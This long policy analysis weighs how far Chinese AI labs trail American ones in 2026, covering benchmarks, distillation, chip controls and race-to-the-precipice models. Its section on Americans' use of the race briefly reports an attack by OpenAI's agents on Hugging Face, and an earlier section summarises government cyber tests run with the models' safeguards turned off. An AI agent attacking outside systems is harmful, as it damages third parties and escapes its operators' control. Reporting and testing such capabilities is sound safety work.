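### Why the measurements disagree

The percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the two scores as 1,503 and 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6 percent, though no model had changed. On this scale, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters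 preferred OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 to its much smaller budget version, GPT-5 mini, by about the same margin.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Scores have little room to differ when both models get most of the questions right. LiveBench is also a single benchmark, and only 3 of the 15 models in its ranking were Chinese.

Ranks have a different weakness, which is that they don't show the size of the gap. A model in ninth place could be a few weeks behind the leader or a year. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 dropped from third to ninth in two months because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* points out that the November scores are hard to compare with the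 summer's because Artificial Analysis had changed its method. The new version includes a test of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. But Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by 8 points and only four months. Both figures can be right only if the closed models were gaining roughly 24 points a year. So when the leader speeds up, a follower can appear to be catching up in months while it stays just as far behind in ability.

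A gap given in months can also refer to the past or the future. Most estimates count the months since the leader had the follower's present ability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is a forecast and much less certain. Tang Jie's June prediction about Claude Fable 5 was of the second kind.

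Developers' own scores make the gap between Chinese and American models harder to judge. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, and that it nearly matched the American models only in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It also notes that the gap is widening according to CAISI but fairly steady according to Artificial Analysis.

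All of these figures compare public models. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven. The best estimate of the gap in December is probably seven months or a little more between public models, and about nine months between the labs' best models, released or not.

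### Kimi K3

Some people thought in the summer of 2026 that the gap had closed, mainly because of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any recent flagship from Z.ai or DeepSeek. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's general ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40 percent less.

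A comparison with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, would have put China only a few weeks behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

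K3 did much worse than the best American models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so these results measure the models' full abilities, which may be more than customers can get them to use.

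K3 was therefore level with the frontier in one commercially important skill and well behind in another. Chinese labs have good reason to concentrate on coding, because customers pay the most for it, but a model that is strong in only a few areas will look closer to the frontier than it is overall.

### Copying, hiring and releasing quickly

Epoch AI describes three ways for a lab to keep up with a rival that has ten times as much compute, and Chinese labs use all three. A lab can invent better methods faster than the rival does, copy the rival's methods, or train on answers from the rival's models.

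Copying can be quick. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A lab that learned a rival's whole recipe on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival moved ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying were easy.

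Chinese labs save some of this work by sharing research, which lets them build on one another's experiments instead of paying to repeat them. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek developed, and Z.ai was already using DeepSeek's training recipes. But American labs can read the same papers, so open research speeds up Chinese labs without necessarily narrowing the gap.

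The young staff who impressed foreign visitors in April are another advantage. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert attributes much of Z.ai's success to its close ties with Tsinghua University. Z.ai's team built GLM-5.3, announced in August, on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it greatly through far more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. The new model had about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3 but beat it on many benchmarks.

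American labs have skilled people too, and pay them more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns a salary of about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It thinks this is one reason most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Talent can explain why Chinese labs do well for their size, but it is less likely to explain how they keep up with much larger rivals that also hire Chinese graduates.

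Lambert thinks the biggest factor is probably the time between finishing a model and releasing it. He estimates that Z.ai takes days while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese labs use the time saved to keep improving their scores. The will to catch up directly affects this delay, because a lab that badly wants to look competitive can skip some of the checks. But faster release mostly narrows the gap that customers see, and does little to narrow the gap between what researchers on the two sides have already built.

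Chinese labs also save money by waiting. American companies that sell training environments, which are sets of practice tasks for models, often sell them to Chinese labs too. ChinaTalk argues that a lab that buys them a few months late can pay much less for the same result.

### Distillation in practice

CNAS (2026) notes that many developers use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor secretly distills their models in violation of their terms of service.

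The alleged activity grew quickly, though part of the increase may be due to better detection. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Anthropic had counted more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks.

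On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation to extract abilities from American models. Beijing rejected the charge, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. In July, Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary published in May, calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

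These replies address different accusations. The Fudan commentary defends the technique, but the American complaint is about secret accounts and broken contracts. Moonshot's statement could be true even if the company had also trained on Claude's answers, because a model can improve for more than one reason. On the other side, the published counts come from companies that compete with the labs they accuse, and they measure how many questions someone asked, not how much a model improved.

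Evidence of how much distillation helps is patchy. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters that scored 72.6 percent on the AIME maths competition, close to R1's 79.8. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save a lab several times its compute, but probably not ten times.

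The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about six and a half months. Lambert does not consider distillation the major factor. A lab cannot distil the training environments, the systems that run them or the knowledge of how to combine them, and GLM-5.3 improved through work in these areas.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious requests, which tests how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In late November, Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business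 Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If so, distillation mattered more to Z.ai than Lambert thought in August. But the company still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in November.

The defences are also incomplete. A programmer who uses Claude through its programming interface can still see its edits and commands, even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and run tests to check which ones worked. Coding ability is therefore hard to protect, and it is the skill most useful for building the next model.

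### Chips and money

The main thing Chinese labs lack is compute. ChinaTalk cites the IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Moonshot reportedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The United States bans the sale of these chips to Chinese companies, and China blocks their import. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot had to piece together capacity from several cloud providers. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

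If the reports are right, Moonshot wanted to catch up badly enough to get around both governments' rules, and Beijing's wish for self-reliance was making the work more difficult for Chinese labs.

Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Using satellite images of the cooling equipment and other evidence, Epoch AI estimated that the site has as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. China has enough electricity, but Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Huawei's with the same power, so a Chinese site with an equal power supply would still have only 40 percent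 of the compute.

China's production of AI chips will be slow to improve because the chips need a type of fast memory that China can hardly make. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, produces a version that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but can use only a fifth of its output. Epoch AI expects that Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory that year. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because Chinese companies could supply most of the country's AI chips even if there were too few to meet demand.

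Engineers also lose time when they switch to Chinese chips, because they have to rewrite and test software built for Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese labs will keep preferring Western chips for training.

DeepSeek is trying to make the switch anyway. It is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and moving its software libraries from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative, according to Tom's Hardware. Running models for customers is easier than training them, because a fault spoils one answer rather than a training run of several weeks. Huawei chips that were only good enough for running models would still help with training by freeing more Nvidia chips for it.

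Money also limits the pace. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs's projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion by the summer, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*, but had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out. The smaller labs lose money and depend on new models to attract investors, so a delay can leave them without the money they need for the next one.

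### The chip rules of 2026

The US loosened its export controls on 15 January, when the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. China in effect blocked these imports, though many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

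The rules then became stricter. Under guidance from the spring, companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 19 November a new rule extended the controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so must in some cases get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

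Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented compute and prefers foreign providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. An unnamed source told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all of its foreign compute, the company expected the gap between releases to grow from six months to 12 or longer, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. That is a worst case, and Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

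A longer interval matters because a lab falls further behind between releases. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind the frontier at release and the Americans advance steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the gap grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the gap grows to 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese labs would release models in the meantime, so China as a whole would fall less far behind than Moonshot.

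Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Alibaba plans to train its Qwen models increasingly on its own chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips, which Chinese start-ups lack.

Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would have an effect sooner than the loss of foreign compute, because labs use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training. Losing foreign compute would harm pretraining most, and therefore the next generation of flagship models. Paul Triolo called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

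### How long a lag the shortage of compute should cause

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far behind China ought to be. Imagine two labs that know the same methods, one of which has R times as much compute. If training becomes g times more efficient every year, the smaller lab can match the larger lab's present model once efficiency has grown R-fold. That takes

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

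Colossus 2 has about 14 times the compute of Horinger. If efficiency triples every year, the lag would be ln 14 ÷ ln 3, or 2.4 years, about four times the gap Epoch AI observes.

One reason is that Horinger is a single site with less than 2 percent of China's AI compute. ServerNews reports that the IFP puts the national total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. That makes R slightly more than 7 for the two countries. For the leading labs, the IFP's ratio of 16 is more relevant.

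A growth rate of 3 is also too low for 2026. The IFP calculates that 16 times the compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, which in the formula requires a growth rate (g) of about 13. This rate probably includes more than better training methods. For example, if efficiency triples each year and both sides' compute quadruples, their effective compute grows twelvefold. The growth rate of 13 is inferred from the IFP's result, not measured directly from efficiency, but it is a better guide to recent progress.

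| Compute ratio | R | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute, United States to China | 7 | 21 months | 9 months |
| Colossus 2 to Horinger | 14 | 29 months | 12 months |
| Leading American to leading Chinese labs | 16 | 30 months | 13 months |

The IFP attributes the remaining difference, between 13 months and about six and a half, to distillation. With g at 13, six and a half months of progress is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. This matches Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a lab several times its compute but not ten times. Both estimates draw on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Quick releases and cheap training environments must also account for some of the difference between 13 months and six and a half.

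The will to catch up leads Chinese labs to copy, distil, buy second-hand and release early. Although motivation does not produce chips, these habits together make a 16-fold disadvantage in compute feel more like a fourfold one.

The formula also suggests that the November rule will hurt particular companies more than the country. The IFP estimates that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. With g at 13, losing the rented compute would add a little over a month to the lag, and losing both would add almost three months in total. With g at 3, losing the rented compute would add about three months, and losing both about six and a half. These figures assume that labs can move their work to the remaining chips. Moonshot apparently cannot, since its source said that compute available inside China would not make up the shortfall.

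### Whether a fast follower can take the lead

A lab that only copies and distils can approach the frontier but cannot pass it, because it has nothing to copy once it gets there. Inventing new methods is the only one of Epoch AI's three ways to keep up that can put a lab ahead. Staying close behind still makes it easier to take the lead, since a lab six months behind needs a smaller breakthrough than one two years behind.

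Kimi K3 took the lead in front-end coding, so a follower can get ahead in one area by concentrating its effort there. A general lead would be much harder to gain. A shortage of compute pushes Chinese labs to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to make more discoveries overall, because testing ideas takes compute. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models. When a Chinese lab publishes a discovery, American labs can apply it with many times more chips.

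Yao Shunyu's comparison with electric cars is therefore only partly convincing. Chinese carmakers overtook foreign ones in an industry where China could build as many factories and batteries as it wanted. In AI, China cannot yet make the most important input in quantity. If Chinese factories could do so in the 2030s, the skills labs are now developing as followers would be worth much more.

By then the leaders may have another advantage, because labs with more compute can run more AI systems to do their research. Epoch AI expects this to matter more over the next few years. The gap could then widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Lambert points to an effect in the other direction. If models learn to improve from what their users do, labs that release within days will start collecting that experience months before labs that wait.

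## How Chinese catching up affects the pace in the United States

### How a mistaken belief can speed up development

American developers would hurry even if China had no AI industry, because they compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. Chinese progress adds to this pressure. A good Chinese model can win business from American companies. It can also lead Americans to believe that a hostile government is about to build AGI first, which would make slowing down look dangerous even to people who think AI itself is dangerous.

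The second effect depends on what Americans believe about Chinese aims, so it can be strong even if those beliefs are wrong. If Washington mistakenly thinks Beijing is racing, it may lift rules on its own companies and tighten restrictions on China's. Beijing cannot tell whether the Americans are frightened or want to dominate, so it may speed up to be safe, which would give Washington evidence for its original belief. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one country does to protect itself makes another feel less safe. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of Cambridge essays that also warn that talk of an AI arms race can be self-fulfilling.

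A country that falsely believes its rival is racing may give up precautions to win, which can do harm even if the rival never reacts.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

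A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Its chance of success is then just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it has no reason to overtake as long as

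s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A lead of 0.5 means that the leader is ahead by half of what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, a follower with full enmity could win with a safety level just under 0.2. It would take that risk, because about a one-in-five chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.5, where the follower could draw level only by dropping every precaution and making a disaster certain. If the follower catches up until the lead is only 0.1, the leader can keep hardly any precautions.

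Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity between teams is at its maximum. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have a 1 in 2 chance of disaster. If they know everyone's capability, the chance averages 2 in 3, and with five teams it averages 5 in 6. In this model, the public rankings that show how close Chinese models are would tend to increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

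How much safety the leader chooses depends only on its lead over the second-best team, which in 2026 has been another American company. When Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth, the new models that overtook it came from four American firms. If each team is a company, a Chinese lab that moves up from ninth to fifth does not change the leader's choice. The gap between American and Chinese companies would matter if the American companies agreed to slow down together, because the nearest competitor outside the agreement would then be Chinese.

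### If one side is not trying to be first

In the model, every team would take extra risks to win, all teams feel the same enmity, and the first powerful AI ends the contest. These assumptions don't fit a fast follower content to come second. Many people in Chinese AI expect to catch up even if Americans reach AGI first, so they see second place as worth much more than nothing.

A follower with no enmity gains nothing by sacrificing safety to overtake the leader, so the leader could take full precautions however small its lead. But if a leader with a lead of 0.1 wrongly believes that such a follower has full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and its mistake creates a 90 percent chance of disaster where there could have been none.

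The leader can also make the opposite mistake. If it takes full precautions and the follower turns out to be determined to win, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.9. The chance of disaster is then about 10 percent instead of 90, which is far better for the world. But a leader who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as a disaster would count either outcome as a total loss. Much of the American argument about slowing down is about how bad a Chinese victory would be, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about Chinese intentions.

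*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that two sides can race while expecting racing to leave them worse off. It assumes that the United States and China are both accelerating towards AGI, which is the disputed point. Nobody has measured either country's enmity, or how many months of delay full precautions would cause, so these models can show which beliefs matter but can't be used to estimate the probability of a real disaster.

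### How Americans use the race

In September 2026 several AI industry leaders called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not want them to halt training. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

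WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump answered those calls by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Both men allowed for some guardrails, but Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) notes that Trump gave no specifics.

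David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, instead told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. So the government was declining to make all the companies slow down together, though it was not ordering any of them to hurry. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals, and Amodei had said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Fear of China therefore helps to keep American companies racing against each other.

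Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argued in April 2026 that technology companies had done much to build the narrative of an AI race with China. One of them, Yi-Ling Liu, makes the case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

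The requests became broader as the industry grew. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites the rivalry in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and defence contractors used the same argument. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and its chief executive later told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings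 them government patronage.

This is good evidence that companies have profited from the race story, but weaker evidence that they created it. Liu dates American fears to the Chinese plan of 2017, which was real and did set a target for leading the world. Liu also traces the 2022 chip controls to officials with backgrounds in research centres, some of whom were worried about AGI. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the race model. Nvidia opposes the controls, so they are hardly a simple case of industry getting its way. (Transformer's main funder also paid for some of these research centres, as the article discloses.)

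Officials have also used the story to support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping American chips from China, while Sacks used it to argue for selling them, on the grounds that America wins if the world runs on its technology. Since the story can support either policy, it probably isn't what decides between them. Sacks also said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, when Washington had barely noticed the model, so its success can't have been the reason.

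Fear of China has probably affected AI regulation in the United States more than AI spending. Companies that expect AGI to be enormously profitable would build data centres anyway, but the case against regulating those companies would be much weaker if legislators did not think China could overtake the United States.

### The case for staying ahead

The companies may be right even if they are self-interested. Chinese labs are only months behind the best American ones, so if American companies stopped for two years and Chinese ones did not, China would very likely lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) quotes a version of this objection from the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed to Eddie Wu's plans for superintelligence and wrote that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

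China's present aims offer only limited reassurance. A lab that never planned to be first could end up ahead if the leader stopped. The Chinese government might care mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals now, but change its mind once a Chinese company had the most powerful AI in the world. American planners have to consider what China could do with a lead as well as what it says it wants.

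An American pause would give Chinese models time to catch up with the tools that defenders use against cyberattacks. Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models in government tests, but its successors will be better, and if they are open-weight, nobody will be able to withdraw them.

Amodei accepts much of this. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the September essay's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wants to slow down and hold China back at the same time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation.

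The race model gives this plan some support, because a larger lead allows more safety. At full enmity, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 90 to 50 percent. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to work on safety.

A lead over China makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. An American company has little reason to use its lead over China for safety work while another American company is right behind it. Holding China back without any agreement within the United States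 may therefore gain time that nobody uses for safety.

### Whether the United States could provoke China

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes the United States to three dangers. The first is losing the race. The second is war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, and because AI would make the balance of power harder to judge. The third is that both countries could lose control of the AI they build.

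They think these risks are unnecessary because China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find that China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it wanted to reach it first. So far they also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They doubt that the US government has been racing consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. But they fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

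Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay show how this could happen. A worried rival might have welcomed the essay's call for slower development, but the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" because of its measures against China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), the same newspaper quotes Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. State media have reasons to portray America as hostile, but here they were describing measures that Amodei had openly proposed.

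American talk of a race may also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after Washington published an action plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the declaration made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, from someone with a reason to ask Americans to change their tone, but the effect is plausible.

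So far, though, Beijing has responded to American pressure with a huge effort to make chips, not a crash programme to build AGI. Four years of chip controls made self-reliance more urgent and angered some engineers. China may be harder to provoke into a race to AGI than Rendall and colleagues fear. Or its leaders may still doubt that AGI is close, in which case a sudden American breakthrough could matter more than speeches.

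Rendall and colleagues recommend safety research that the United States could share even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to AI, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing would have a drawback, because methods that make a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful.

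### Whether a fast follower would slow down

ChinaTalk doubts the common American assumption that Chinese AI companies would keep up their pace and take the lead if American companies slowed down. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less new work to learn from.

How much this matters depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following the United States. If the American lead equals seven months of progress at the present pace, the time until China catches up would be as follows.

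| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 months |
| Stopped | Half | 14 months |
| Half | Full | 14 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 months |
| Half | Half | Never |

If half of Chinese progress depends on new American work, the second and fourth rows apply. Chinese labs would then catch up in a little over a year if American labs stopped, and in more than two years if American labs continued at half speed. The real times would probably be shorter, because Chinese labs could at first keep learning from models that are already public.

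Slowing down by limiting compute would shorten the American lead by less than one might think. Halving American compute would reduce the expected lead by about three months under the formula and faster growth rate used earlier for the gap, or by nearly eight months under the slower rate.

American companies could also keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects that this would preserve the actual gap between American and Chinese labs' capabilities, and might widen it. If American labs waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to distil the new models. Customers would see a smaller gap because they can compare only released models. But the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the labs, which is what worries Amodei most.

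ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead. That conclusion depends heavily on how much distillation helps Chinese labs, which is disputed. If Nathan Lambert is right that distillation is not the major factor in their progress, a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese labs less.

Chinese companies would also slow down only because they had to. A Chinese company that cares more about profit than AGI still wants the better product, and an American pause would be a chance to win customers abroad. Chinese companies also fear one another, so none of them could easily stop while ByteDance continued. The Chinese advisers who rejected a slowdown in December did so because they thought China needed development, and they didn't mention needing to beat America to AGI. China is less likely to sprint for the lead if it isn't racing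 to AGI, but that is no reason to expect it to slow down voluntarily.

### What a joint slowdown would need

Roussel and colleagues extend the race model to two countries that each choose to race or to pause. In their version, racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, which can be worse than losing. Depending on the numbers used, both countries pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the other country races.

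Americans fear that last outcome. Suppose the lead is 0.2, second place is worth nothing to either country, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. In the paper's equations, the leader does best to pause, even if its rival keeps racing, once a disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until a disaster is 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If second place is worth 30 percent of first place, the laggard's threshold falls to 2.2. Talk of "whoever wins AI, wins" makes a pause harder to agree on because it implies to the other side that second place is worth nothing.

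The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies this model to Amodei's plan and argues that the laggard will stop when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it has fewer chips. This is true in the model, where a larger lead does not make the laggard more willing to pause. But a larger lead does reduce the laggard's chance of winning against a leader that has paused, from 38 percent with a lead of 0.2 to 3 percent with a lead of 0.5. Chip controls could therefore protect a leader that slows down, but only fear of the technology would make the laggard stop too. Xi's warning about loss of control suggests that this fear is growing in Beijing, though it has not yet led him to ask for a slower pace.

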